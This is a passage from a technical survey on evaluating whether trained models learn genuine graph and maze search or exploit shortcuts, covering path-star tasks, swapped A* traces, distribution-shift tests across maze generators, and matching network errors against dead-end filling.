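Training weighs these effects against each other. Let φ be the probability the model gives to a pair being connected, and let D be how much a stronger heuristic channel would raise the pair's score. The heuristic channel shrinks if, averaged over the training graphs,

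sum of D over unconnected pairs > sum of D(1 − φ)/φ over connected pairs

A connected pair with φ = 0.99 contributes about 0.01 × D to the right-hand side, while one with φ = 0.01 contributes 99 × D. So a few distant pairs that the algorithmic channel can't reach can outweigh many wrong answers elsewhere.

Early in training, φ is low even for nearby pairs, so both channels grow. Once the model has learned the easy pairs, the outcome depends on how many connected graphs are too deep for it. By the same formula, the training set needs disconnected graphs, since only unconnected pairs penalise the heuristic channel. Perfect mazes are always connected, so a model trained on them for this task could answer "connected" every time.

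#### What the proofs assume

The proof that 3^L is the limit requires nonnegative weights and at least (7/3) × 3^L + 2 vertices. The analysis of training also assumes that every layer treats vertex names alike, that training averages over the whole distribution of random graphs, and that the loss has a particular form.

Ye and colleagues prove that the heuristic channel disappears if the inequality above holds where training ends up, which is their most important assumption. They don't prove that a given share of shallow graphs makes it hold, so the practical advice depends on their experiments.

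Those experiments support it well. With no constraint on their weights, simplified two-layer models got more than 99% of pairs right up to a distance of 9, and three-layer models did so up to 27. Both were unreliable at longer distances. Standard two-layer transformers also had a limit of 9. When Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer model only on random graphs with a diameter of at most 9, it also solved the two chains and did better on the two cliques.

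Removing too many of the deeper graphs causes a different failure. A one-layer model did best overall when the maximum training diameter was 3. With a maximum of 2, it solved very short chains but failed on slightly longer ones, and with a maximum of 4, it struggled on both. Including a small share of graphs that were too deep did no harm.

### Match the depth of the graphs to the model

The approach that adds deep examples and the one that removes them conflict less than they seem to. Saparov and colleagues used six-layer models, which had more layers than a look-ahead of 20 requires, so their balanced distribution added examples that were deep for a random graph but not too deep for the models. The naive distribution resembles the training set that Ye and colleagues capped at a diameter of 2, because both contain too few examples near the model's depth limit. Together, the results suggest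 training on all depths up to that limit, with many examples close to it and few beyond it.

A tester can find the limit for a particular model by training it once, plotting accuracy against the distance between vertices, and noting where accuracy drops. The formula 3^L gives a first estimate. The longest path in a 10×10 backtracker maze covers about 50 cells on average, so three layers would usually be too few and four would usually be enough.

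Look-ahead and diameter can differ greatly, however. A path of 100 steps whose false branches all end after one step has a look-ahead of 1 but a diameter of at least 100. A model could choose every next step correctly by rejecting dead ends, but if a four-layer model had to decide whether the two ends are connected, the graph would exceed its diameter limit of 81. The cap on training graphs should therefore use whichever measure fits the question the model has to answer.

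Matching depth also doesn't explain why larger graphs are hard to learn. A balanced graph with 31 vertices has a look-ahead of at most 15, which four doublings cover, yet larger models didn't consistently learn such graphs more easily. A model may be able to represent a search but fail to learn it during training.

Another option is to change the model's depth instead of the graphs. A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so the number of loops can change after training. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) trains such models on 8,192 Erdős–Rényi graphs and tests them on random graphs from other distributions. For each test graph, the paper identifies a range of loop counts that gives the right answer for every pair, and training with more loops widens this range. The training depth still determines which harder graphs the model can solve, so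 it needs to be chosen carefully.

### When the training objective creates the shortcut

Even without a cue in the graphs, the way a model learns from them can create a shortcut. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrate this with the path-star task. The graph is a star whose arms all have the same length, and the goal is at the end of one arm. The model receives the edges in random order and has to write out the whole path from the centre to the goal. Take a star with two arms:

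```
S → A → B → G
S → X → Y → Z
```

If the goal is G, the answer is S, A, B, G. Language models usually learn by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each item of the answer given the correct items before it. To predict B after S and A, the model only has to find the edge that leaves A. It can find G the same way, so only the choice between A and X requires looking ahead.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this trick the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the trick, it learns nothing more from B and G, and it has to learn the choice of arm from a single item. This is hard because the model must trace the whole arm back from the goal, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. If each of four steps could be any of ten operations, only one of the 10⁴ combinations would be right, whereas learning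 the steps one at a time would take at most 40 attempts.

In their experiments, transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, learned 200,000 training graphs perfectly. On new graphs with d arms, they chose the right arm about one time in d, which is chance. When the researchers supplied a random first vertex, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

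With two arms of three vertices each, such a model gets an average of 2.5 out of 3 vertices right (83%) if the scorer supplies the correct earlier vertices. It gets only half of the whole paths right. Long corridors in mazes inflate per-move scores in the same way.

Writing the path backwards from the goal made the task easy, because each vertex then has only one possible predecessor. Hiding the earlier items of the answer during training also worked on some of the easier graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan took the original failure as evidence that predicting one item at a time may be a poor way to learn planning in general.

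#### Later work on the path-star task

That wider conclusion has not held up well. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the failure but found that the cheat was only part of the problem. Models also failed when they had to predict only the first vertex of the arm, where the cheat is impossible. They also overfitted because they almost never saw the same graph with two different goals. Adding copies of each graph with other goals helped most kinds of model. With these copies, a larger transformer that could attend both forwards and backwards in its input solved the task in nearly every run.

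In another of these experiments, models succeeded when the edges of each arm were listed together and in order. But Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, points out that this introduces a new shortcut, because the right first vertex is always a fixed number of positions before the goal. The order in which a program lists the edges can therefore let a model succeed without search.

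The 2025 paper shows that standard language models trained to predict the next item can learn the task. Several changes to the training data work on small graphs:

- using arms of different lengths
- placing the goal anywhere along an arm, not only at its end
- training on trees with a particular branching pattern and testing on stars

All of these give the model easier versions of the same problem, so it can learn to trace one step back, then two, and so on. Frydenlund thinks this is also why Saparov and colleagues succeeded where Bachmann and Nagarajan failed. Saparov's graphs varied in shape and depth, while each path-star model was trained on stars of only one size. The Clever Hans cheat remained available in several of the successful versions, so removing a shortcut isn't always necessary for learning the task.

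None of these methods kept working as the arms became longer or more numerous. Results also differed between runs. In the original setting, varying the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs, so a researcher who trained the model once would probably have reported a failure.

Frydenlund also doubts that the task measures planning. In one experiment, the model had to match the first vertex of every arm with its last, which requires no choice between arms. It could identify the first and last vertices but usually failed to match them, so the difficulty may lie in reconstructing an arm from shuffled edges. Mazes written as coordinates avoid part of this difficulty because the coordinates show which cells are next to each other, so a failure on path-star graphs is weak evidence about how models handle mazes.

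### Why cues are so hard to remove

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that some cues come from the problem itself, however carefully the generator samples. They gave BERT, an early transformer language model, a list of facts and "if… then" rules and asked whether a statement followed from them. They showed that BERT had enough capacity for this task by setting its weights by hand so that it solved every problem of up to ten steps. The training problems needed at most six.

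One program generated problems by drawing random rules and facts and then working out the answer. The other first decided which statements were true and then drew rules that fitted them. Both could produce any problem in the set. The table shows accuracy on problems that need six steps.

| Training problems | Accuracy on the same kind | Accuracy on another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Rules first | 95.5% | 57.3% (answers first) |
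| Answers first | 99.0% | 69.2% (rules first) |
| Both | 95.6% | 55.2% (answers first, with more alternative proofs) |

One of the cues was the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so the answer is more often "yes" in problems with more rules. Among the rules-first problems with 80 rules, the answer was "yes" 92.7% of the time. Maze tests that ask whether the goal is reachable have the same kind of cue, because opening a wall can connect two cells but never separate them.

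The usual remedy is to discard examples until the cue no longer predicts the answer. If a cue is right with probability p, and p is above one half, the number of examples needed for each one kept is

1 / (2(1 − p))

Balancing a rule that picks the right branch in 80% of next-step questions would require 2.5 times as many questions. Zhang and colleagues balanced the number of rules in this way for most of their problems, and accuracy on six-step answers-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

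But cues predict the answer better in combination. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "yes", and balancing them required 5.5 times as many examples. Among those whose average number of rules per conclusion also fell in a narrow range, 97.5% had the answer "yes", and balancing required 20 times as many. When the problems also had to have an exact number of rules, the figures rose to 99.1% and about 56 times. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing many cues together is computationally infeasible.

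This argument is about how much work filtering takes, and it doesn't prove that every possible dataset contains a usable cue. The balanced distribution avoids much of that work by including false branches of the right length from the start. But building examples around a chosen answer doesn't guarantee that a model will generalise, since the answers-first program did that too and BERT still failed. The evidence that Saparov and colleagues' model searches therefore comes less from how they built its training graphs than from its scores on other distributions and the algorithm they found inside it.

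## Test on mazes from other generators

A shortcut depends on a regularity that the training generator produces, and another generator may not produce it. A distribution-shift test therefore tests a model trained on one kind of maze on another kind, without further training. The results are easy to misread because a model can score just as well when its shortcut works on both kinds of maze, and can score worse for reasons unrelated to search.

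### Two training generators and five test generators

Valmeekam and colleagues ran the most informative experiment of this kind. They trained two transformers with 380 million parameters each from scratch, one on 500,000 Wilson mazes and the other on 500,000 grids from the Searchformer generator, which turns 30% to 50% of the squares into walls at random. They then tested both on 1,000 new mazes from each of five generators.

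Each training example contained a maze, a record of an A* search through it (the trace) and the route that the search found (the plan). A trace consists of steps like these:

```
create 17 11 c1 c3
close 17 11 c1 c3
```

The "create" step adds the square (17, 11) to the list of squares still to examine. The square is one move from the start and, ignoring walls, three moves from the goal. The "close" step takes it off the list so that the search can examine its neighbours. In the test, the model receives only the maze and has to write both the trace and the plan.

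Since A* follows exact rules, a program can check a trace by replaying it. The checker rejects a trace at the first step that is malformed, enters a wall, moves to a square that isn't adjacent, or tries to close a square that isn't on the list. It also rejects traces that never reach the goal or that lead to a different plan from the one the model gives. It doesn't check whether the search examined the most promising square first or whether the plan is the shortest.

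The table shows the share of mazes with a correct plan and, in brackets, the share of those plans that came with a valid trace.

| Test mazes | Model trained on Wilson mazes | Model trained on Searchformer-style grids |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 79.9% (97.7%) | 40.8% (89.0%) |
| Kruskal | 83.2% (97.2%) | 44.6% (93.0%) |
| Backtracker | 54.0% (92.0%) | 19.9% (85.4%) |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.0% | 62.1% (85.2%) |
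| Searchformer-style | 0.0% | 56.2% (81.1%) |

Small differences in this table mean little, because with 1,000 mazes per set, chance alone could produce a gap of about three points. Differences between training runs can be larger. When Valmeekam and colleagues retrained the Searchformer-style model from a different random starting point, its score on mazes from its own generator rose from 56.2% to 64.9%.

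### What the scores on loop-free mazes show

Kruskal mazes have nearly the same path lengths and dead ends as Wilson mazes, so switching to them barely changes the test. The Wilson-trained model's 83.2% is therefore little more informative than its 79.9%.

The backtracker is a better test. It makes longer paths with fewer junctions, but its mazes still have no loops. Dead-end filling, wall following and A* solve all of these mazes, so the drop to 54.0% shows that the model doesn't reliably carry out any of these procedures.

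The drop alone doesn't show which change caused it. If a model made mistakes at a constant rate per move, its score would fall from 79.9% to 54.0% on paths about 2.7 times as long. Corner-to-corner backtracker solutions are about 4.2 times as long as Wilson solutions on a 100×100 grid, and the ratio should be smaller on the 15×15 mazes used here. Much of the drop could therefore come from path length rather than branching.

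### Why failure on caves has several possible causes

Drunkard's-walk and Searchformer-style mazes have loops, but their prompts also look different from those of perfect mazes. On the 30×30 grids that Valmeekam and colleagues use, where walls take up squares of their own, a perfect maze always has 449 free squares, so every prompt lists 451 walls. The squares where four cells meet are always walls, so no 2×2 block of squares is fully open. These facts hold for Wilson, Kruskal and backtracker mazes.

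| Test mazes | Loops | Wall squares out of 900 | Open 2×2 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, Kruskal, backtracker | none | 451 | none |
| Searchformer-style | usually many | 270 to 450 | common |
| Drunkard's walk | usually many | depends on the setting | common |
| No obstacles, with a border of walls | everywhere inside | 416 | everywhere inside |

Loops also require a step of A* that a Wilson-trained model has never encountered in training. In a perfect maze, the only open neighbour that the search has already reached is the square it came from. In a maze with loops, the search can reach a square by two routes and must detect that the square is already recorded.

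The Wilson-trained model's errors suggest that unfamiliar input is part of the problem. The published error counts, which appear to pool all five test sets, list 1,788 of 5,000 traces as having malformed steps. At most about 910 of these can come from the three sets of perfect mazes, because the other traces in those sets were valid. That leaves at least 870 malformed traces among the 2,000 from mazes with loops. Some of these may just have hit the model's 32,000-token limit, but a model that stops writing proper A* steps has failed before it can be judged on choosing a good route.

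*Performative Thinking?*, the companion paper, tested the Wilson-trained model on an even simpler case, 100 grids with no obstacles inside a border of walls four squares thick. The open area is 22×22 squares, and a random start and goal in it are about 15 moves apart on average. The model found a valid plan in only 5 of the grids, and it often kept writing its trace until it reached the token limit.

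Moving toward the goal solves all of these grids, so the model wasn't following that rule. The result doesn't distinguish between the other explanations. Dead-end filling would fail here because an open area has no dead ends, but a learned search that only works in narrow corridors would fail too.

A larger model did better on one of the cave generators. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes written out as text. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 14.5% of drunkard's-walk mazes. Afterwards, it solved 53.4% if the training data included correct traces and 61.5% if it included only plans. Training only on perfect mazes therefore doesn't always make a model fail on caves, although this model's earlier training may have included other mazes. The fine-tuned model still solved at most 6.0% of Searchformer-style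 mazes.

### Swapped traces

The Wilson-trained model's correct plans nearly always come with a valid trace, which makes it look as if the model finds its plans by A*. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by pairing each training maze with its own correct plan but a different maze's trace. A model trained this way learns to write traces that look like A* but are unrelated to the maze it is given.

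| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Backtracker | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, plans only | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

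The models trained on swapped data produced no valid traces, yet they did about as well as the others, and far better on some sets. Training with a different random starting point or a different shuffle of the traces gave similar results.

Such a model can't get its plan from the search it writes down, because that search is of a different maze. The network must find the route internally. Writing a trace does help, since the model trained only on plans solved just 10.0% of Wilson mazes. The extra tokens may give the network more computation before it chooses its first move, but the experiment doesn't test this.

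The Wilson-trained model with unswapped traces solved none of the drunkard's-walk mazes, but the one with swapped traces, trained on the same mazes and plans, solved 11.7%. Some of the first model's failures may therefore come from having to write a correct trace for an unfamiliar maze, rather than from being unable to find a route.

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue from results like these that people shouldn't read a model's intermediate tokens as a record of its reasoning. They also object to saying that such models have learned the algorithm that produced their training traces. Their argument is about what a reader can infer from the tokens, so it leaves open whether the network compares routes internally. An invalid trace is no evidence that the network doesn't compare them.

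After further training by reinforcement learning, the Searchformer-style model trained on correct traces solved 89.1% of mazes from its own generator, up from 56.2%, but the share of its correct plans with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson model trained on swapped traces, also after reinforcement learning, solved 99.5% of Wilson mazes, 99.3% of Kruskal mazes and 81.9% of backtracker mazes, but only 14.4% of drunkard's-walk mazes and 0.4% of Searchformer-style ones. A model that had learned something like dead-end filling would score roughly like this, and so would one that searches well but can't read open grids.

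Correct traces sometimes matter, however. With Qwen3-8B, correct traces gave 99.3% on backtracker mazes, while swapped traces gave 76.6%, no better than the 78.2% for plans only.

The result also carries over only partly to arithmetic word problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on generated problems with up to 15 operations. The model trained on swapped traces correctly answered 82% of new problems in that range, mostly because it did well on the short ones. On problems with 20 to 23 operations it scored about 17%, barely more than the 15% it could get by always answering zero. Training on correct traces gave scores of 58% to 83% at those lengths. A swapped-trace experiment should therefore include problems harder than those in the training set, since similar scores on easy problems can hide a large difference on harder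 ones.

### Harder mazes from the same generator

A shift test can use a single generator and vary the difficulty of the mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces were between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens long, with equal numbers from each 500-token band. They then tested it on easier and harder Wilson mazes, measuring difficulty by A* trace length.

| Length of the A* trace in tokens | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans |
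|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 (training range) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

Some decline is normal, because a longer trace offers more chances for a mistake. But the model does worse on both sides of its training range than a constant error rate per token would produce. If the test mazes in the training range average about 2,250 tokens, the same error rate would give about 52% in the third row, 48% in the last, and around 90% on the easiest mazes, where the model scored only 72.8%.

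A correct implementation of A* would also work outside the training range, so the model hasn't learned one that works at any length. It might still search within the range. Every Wilson prompt lists the same number of walls, so a longer trace also takes the model to positions in the text that it rarely or never reached in training. A model can fail because it can't handle those positions, even if its way of choosing moves is sound.

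The length of the model's trace is no better as a sign of search. On Wilson mazes, ranking problems by the length of the model's traces gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the length of the true A* traces (rank correlation of 0.98). On Searchformer-style mazes, the correlation is 0.02. Someone who tested only on Wilson mazes could easily have concluded that the model works longer on harder problems.

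### Measure how far apart the generators are

The first step in designing a shift test is to measure both sets of mazes. One simple measure compares the shares of cells with no, one, two, three and four open neighbours. If these shares are pᵢ in the training mazes and qᵢ in the test mazes, the distance between them is

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With the shares given earlier, Wilson and backtracker mazes differ by about 0.19 in dead ends, 0.35 in corridor cells, 0.12 in three-way junctions and 0.04 in four-way junctions, which gives a distance of 0.35.

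The answer depends on whether the tester counts the cells of the maze's graph or every free square in the drawing the model receives, including the openings between cells. The next table has a column for each count and gives distances from Wilson mazes, calculated for large grids before any filtering.

| Test mazes | Distance by cells | Distance by squares |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracker | 0.35 | 0.18 |
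| Searchformer-style, 50% walls | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Searchformer-style, 30% walls | 0.40 | 0.53 |

A Searchformer-style grid with 50% walls is closer to a Wilson maze than a backtracker maze is when the comparison counts cells, but about twice as far away when it counts squares. The Wilson-trained model solved 54.0% of backtracker mazes and no Searchformer-style ones, which matches the order by squares. A tester needs both counts because cell counts describe the problem and square counts describe the input. The same formula works for path length, detour ratio and look-ahead after their values are sorted into bands.

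### Change one property at a time

Changing the size of a grid usually changes several other things. Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) show how to separate these effects in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 small grids with lakes, from 3×3 to 6×6, and tested it on grids up to 10×10.

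One version, which received the map and wrote its reasoning as plain descriptions, solved 58% of the larger grids when the start and goal were placed at random. When they were at least six rows or columns apart, farther than in any training grid, it solved 2%. Most of its success on the larger grids had come from starts and goals close enough together to fit on a small grid.

Neuhaus and colleagues placed the small training maps at random positions inside 10×10 grids, so that all grids were the same size and only distance varied. A model that received coordinates and wrote no reasoning then solved 43% of test grids at distance 5, the longest in its training, and 1% at distance 6.

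They also sorted grids by the fewest different directions used by any shortest path. A path that uses three or four directions must move away from the goal at least once, which a two-direction path never does. A model trained on A* traces solved 89% of the larger grids with random starts and goals overall, but only 48% of those that needed three directions and 17% of those that needed four. Training on 1,000 more four-direction grids raised the score on that group from 17% to 55%, so the original training set had contained too few of them.

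The format can affect a model's score as much as the maze does. The fine-tuned versions all trained on the same maps, but on larger grids with distant goals they scored between 1% and 83%, depending on how the map and the reasoning were written. If a model fails a shift test in one format, it is worth repeating the test in another before concluding anything about search.

If every cell has its own token, larger grids can also introduce tokens that the model has never seen. To vary the size of the maze without changing the vocabulary, *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) keeps an 8×8 grid and stops Wilson's algorithm after it has added 16 or 32 of the 64 cells.

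### Separate path length from branching

Wilson and backtracker mazes differ in path length and branching, so a fair comparison has to hold one of them fixed. A tester can generate a large pool of each and keep only the mazes with the same solution length and the same distance from start to goal ignoring walls. Matching these two lengths also fixes the share of moves that lead toward the goal. Any remaining difference in score must then come from the junctions, the false branches or the shape of the path. The tester should report what fraction of each pool was kept, because a backtracker maze with a short solution is atypical.

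The tester can also do the reverse by keeping the walls of a backtracker maze and moving the goal farther from the start. This makes the path longer while the density of junctions stays roughly the same. The library from Ivanitskiy and colleagues can make backtracker mazes with no forks, which are an even cleaner control. If accuracy also falls with length in these mazes, wrong choices between branches can't be the reason.

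Sorting test mazes from one generator into groups can reveal failures that don't show in the average score. *The Confidence Shortcut* groups backtracker mazes by the longest corridor on the solution path. Its models mark each open cell as on or off the path, starting with the cells they are most confident about. With standard training, they solved about 99% of mazes with a corridor of at least 30 cells and 93% of those with at least 60. With a training method that gives more weight to confident predictions, they solved 90% and 56%. When the same models had to mark cells in the order of dead-end filling, they solved 100% of the mazes in the 60-cell group under both training methods, so they had the ability to solve these mazes but had been marking the cells in a bad order.

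### Add loops gradually

Going straight from perfect mazes to caves changes many properties of the maze at once, while percolation allows smaller steps. A 15×15 perfect maze has 196 closed walls between neighbouring cells, so opening each with probability 0.005 adds about one loop on average, and a probability of 0.1 adds about 20. For the smallest steps, it is easier to open exactly one wall, then two, then four.

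If the program draws these mazes with the posts still in place, the input hardly changes. Adding one loop reduces the wall squares from 451 to 450, and there are still no open 2×2 blocks. A model that fails on mazes with one or two loops probably has trouble with the loops themselves. If it solves mazes with 20 loops but fails on caves, the open space or the number of walls is a more likely cause.

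The tester can then add open space separately by clearing posts whose four surrounding walls are all open. Clearing such a post creates a 3×3 room. This doesn't shorten the path between any two cells, because going around the post took as many moves as going through the middle. A drop in accuracy after this change would point to unfamiliar input as the cause.

Loops also make scoring more important. If a test accepts any legal route, as Valmeekam and colleagues' does, extra openings can make a maze easier by adding routes to the goal. A test of whether the model compares routes should accept every shortest path and reject longer ones.

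### Run the simple rules on every test set

Changing the generator tests whether a model relies on a particular rule only if that rule stops working on the new mazes. The simple rules should therefore be run on every test set and scored the same way as the model.

| Rule on the new mazes | Model on the new mazes | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | the model may be following the rule |
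| succeeds | fails | the model doesn't apply the rule reliably |
| fails | succeeds | the model isn't relying on this rule alone |
| fails | fails | the model may be following the rule, or the input may be too unfamiliar |

*2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (Spitznagel and Keuper, 2026) shows why this comparison is needed. Spitznagel and Keuper trained a small network on 1,000 mazes from the Maze-Hard benchmark, which have loops. The network repeatedly updates every square of the grid and learns which other squares to take information from. It found a shortest path in 94.18% of new mazes from the benchmark and, without further training, in 99.4% of 1,000 Prim mazes of the same size. Spitznagel and Keuper call this robust transfer to a new kind of maze.

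But they report no scores for simple rules. If their Prim mazes have no loops, as is usual for that algorithm, dead-end filling would solve all of them, and a network that updates squares in repeated rounds is well suited to it. The Prim mazes may also just be easier, which would explain the higher score of 99.4%. The 94.18% on the benchmark is better evidence against dead-end filling, even though it involves no distribution shift.

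## Compare the model's errors with those of a known rule

Correct answers reveal little about how a model solves mazes, because every procedure that works on a perfect maze returns the same path. Wrong answers are more informative because different rules usually fail in different ways.

The small maze with cells A to L shows this once the wall between K and L is gone. The maze then has one loop, and three procedures give three different outputs:

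| Procedure | Cells marked | Shortest path? |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | A E F J K L | yes |
| Left-hand wall follower | A E F B C D H L | no |
| Dead-end filling | every cell except G and I | no |

Suppose a model marks every cell except G and I. A scorer would record only a failure, but the marks exactly match those of dead-end filling. Even if the start and goal are always marked, the other ten cells can be marked in 1,024 ways, so the match is unlikely to be an accident. A few more such matches on other mazes would practically rule out coincidence.

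No single maze separates all the rules. Here, moving toward the goal gives the same answer as breadth-first search, and the two give different answers only on the original maze.

Knutson and colleagues used this kind of comparison to find out what two published networks had learned.

### Two networks that scale to larger mazes

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) observes that people who can solve small mazes can solve much larger ones with "the very same search techniques" by spending more time. Researchers hoped a network could do this too by applying the same layers repeatedly and running longer on harder problems. The first such networks, trained on 9×9 mazes, could solve 13×13 ones.

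Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, went much further with a network that Knutson and colleagues call DT-Net. It receives the maze as an image and applies one block of layers over and over. Two changes kept it from deteriorating over long runs:

- The block receives the original image again at every iteration, so the network can't lose track of the maze.
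- During training, the network runs for a random number of iterations and then has to improve on the result in another random number. It therefore can't learn behaviour tied to a particular iteration.

Networks trained with at most 30 iterations solved 97% of 59×59 mazes on average, and 74 of 100 mazes at 201×201. Most failures at that size had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464. Bansal and colleagues concluded that the network "autonomously synthesizes a scalable algorithm", but they didn't identify the algorithm.

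The second network, PI-Net, comes from a 2022 paper by Anil and others. It is an implicit network, in which a solver looks for an internal state that the network's layers leave unchanged, and the network computes its answer from that state. Both networks have about 780,000 parameters.

They also trained on the same 50,000 mazes, from the easy-to-hard dataset of Schwarzschild and colleagues. These are backtracker mazes without loops, measuring 9×9 squares, or 5×5 cells. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that they chose both the start and the goal at random, but Knutson and colleagues report that every start is a dead end. The results below favour the second description, since a network trained on random starts should handle them well. Anyone who uses the dataset can check by counting the open neighbours of each start.

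### Three changes to the mazes

Earlier work had tested these networks only on larger mazes, but Knutson and colleagues also moved the start and added loops. The last column of the table below gives the result that dead-end filling must produce.

| Test mazes | DT-Net | PI-Net | Dead-end filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, no loops, dead-end start | all solved up to 99×99 | nearly all solved at smaller sizes, fewer above 59×59 | always right |
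| 9×9, no loops, any start | 72% | 94% | always right |
| With loops, dead-end start | accuracy falls sharply | almost the same as DT-Net | wrong whenever there is a loop |

#### Size

DT-Net solved all 100 mazes at every size when given 3,000 iterations. This is impressive for a network trained on mazes of 5×5 cells, since a 99×99 maze has 50×50 cells. But testing on larger mazes reveals little about which procedure a network has learned, because dead-end filling, wall following and breadth-first search all solve perfect mazes of any size.

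PI-Net's lower scores on large mazes may be due more to its solver than to its rule. It failed every 49×49 maze with a memory limit of 40 stored states, which seems to have been the original setting. Knutson and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000 before running their tests.

Some newer work still varies only the size of the mazes. *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) trains networks of the same type with a critic, a second network that learns to tell the first one's outputs from slightly blurred correct solutions. This raised accuracy on 31×31 mazes from 73.92% to 99.91%. The lower figure is an average over very different runs, one of which solved nearly every maze while another stalled at about 47.9%. All the mazes come from a depth-first generator, and the paper doesn't test mazes with loops or other kinds of start, so the improvement could mean that the networks now fill dead ends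 more reliably.

Tran and colleagues attribute the baseline's failures to the number of plausible but wrong paths, which grows rapidly with maze size. Examining the wrong outputs could test this explanation. A network that hadn't finished filling dead ends would mark the whole solution path plus some leftover branches, whereas one that had chosen a wrong path would leave part of the solution unmarked.

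Two copies of a network trained on the same data can behave differently on larger mazes, so a tester should compare several copies with the rule before attributing the rule to the training method.

#### Loops

Adding loops by percolation made both networks much less accurate, and running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations didn't change its answers.

A rough calculation confirms that 30 iterations should be enough. Each iteration applies five convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring pixels. If all of them use 3×3 filters, as the network's first layer does, information can travel five pixels per iteration. A square is two pixels wide, so information can travel 75 squares in 30 iterations. A 9×9 maze of this type never has more than 65 open squares, even with every wall between neighbouring cells removed. The network therefore settled on a wrong answer even though it had enough iterations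 to use information from the whole maze.

The success rate of dead-end filling on these mazes follows from the number of walls. A perfect maze with 5×5 cells has 16 closed walls between neighbouring cells, and all of them must stay closed. At percolation p, dead-end filling therefore solves a share of

(1 − p)^16

The rule's accuracy is 85% at p = 0.01 and 19% at p = 0.1. A network that follows the rule should have a similar accuracy curve, but so might a network that fails on loops for some other reason. The network's outputs are therefore better evidence than its accuracy.

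### Matching wrong answers

On mazes with loops, DT-Net left the loops in its answers, as dead-end filling does. Knutson and colleagues therefore wrote a program that fills dead ends and compared its outputs with DT-Net's on about 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values, each with its start at a dead end. The outputs were identical on 98.8% of the mazes, including those where both were wrong.

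An overall figure like this could be misleading, because any successful solver agrees with dead-end filling on mazes without loops. That isn't a serious problem here, since the network and the rule disagreed on about 1,700 mazes. Even if only a tenth of all the mazes had loops and every disagreement was among them, the two would still agree on 88% of the mazes with loops. A network that found shortest paths would never agree with dead-end filling on those mazes. A tester should still report results for mazes with and without loops separately, because only the mazes on which the rule fails distinguish it from a correct solver.

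The result also counts against the stronger version of dead-end filling described earlier, which would remove loops that lie off the solution path.

PI-Net's answers often looked similar to those of dead-end filling but rarely matched them exactly. On large mazes and mazes with many loops, PI-Net tended to produce the output of dead-end filling with some stretches missing. Exact matching scores such an answer the same as one that has nothing in common with the rule's output. For a network that deviates slightly from a rule, a better measure is how often its output matches each of two candidate rules on the squares where they disagree.

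### Where DT-Net departs from the rule

Dead-end filling doesn't need the start to be a dead end, because it never closes the start. If DT-Net followed the rule exactly, moving the start wouldn't affect its accuracy. But its accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and was lower when the start had more open neighbours.

With 100 mazes, chance could shift the 72% by about nine points either way, far too little to explain the drop. The average also understates the problem, because some of the random starts were still dead ends. If these made up a tenth of the starts and DT-Net solved all of them, its accuracy on the others was about 69%.

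DT-Net's errors seem to arise close to the start. They were often in the start square or right next to it, and the failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew. If DT-Net made mistakes all along the path, longer paths would have more of them.

In the training mazes, the start had only one open neighbour, which was always on the solution path. The network could therefore have learned to mark every open neighbour of the start, so it would mark extra squares in mazes where the start has several. That would explain errors next to the start, but not the other failures Knutson and colleagues saw, in which large parts of the path were missing. They found no clear pattern in the failures.

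Swapping the start and goal is an easy way to check whether the start is responsible for a failure. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the swap leaves the solution unchanged. According to Knutson and colleagues, only the starts had to be dead ends in training. A tester could take mazes that DT-Net fails to solve, keep those whose goal is a dead end, and swap the two markers. If DT-Net then succeeds, the failure came from the kind of cell the start was in, not from the walls.

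### Training on mazes with loops

Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with different amounts of percolation. They used DT-Net, a simpler implicit network called IT-Net, and FF-Net, which has 30 separate layers and can't run longer on harder mazes. They tested each network on 1,000 mazes for every combination of size and percolation.

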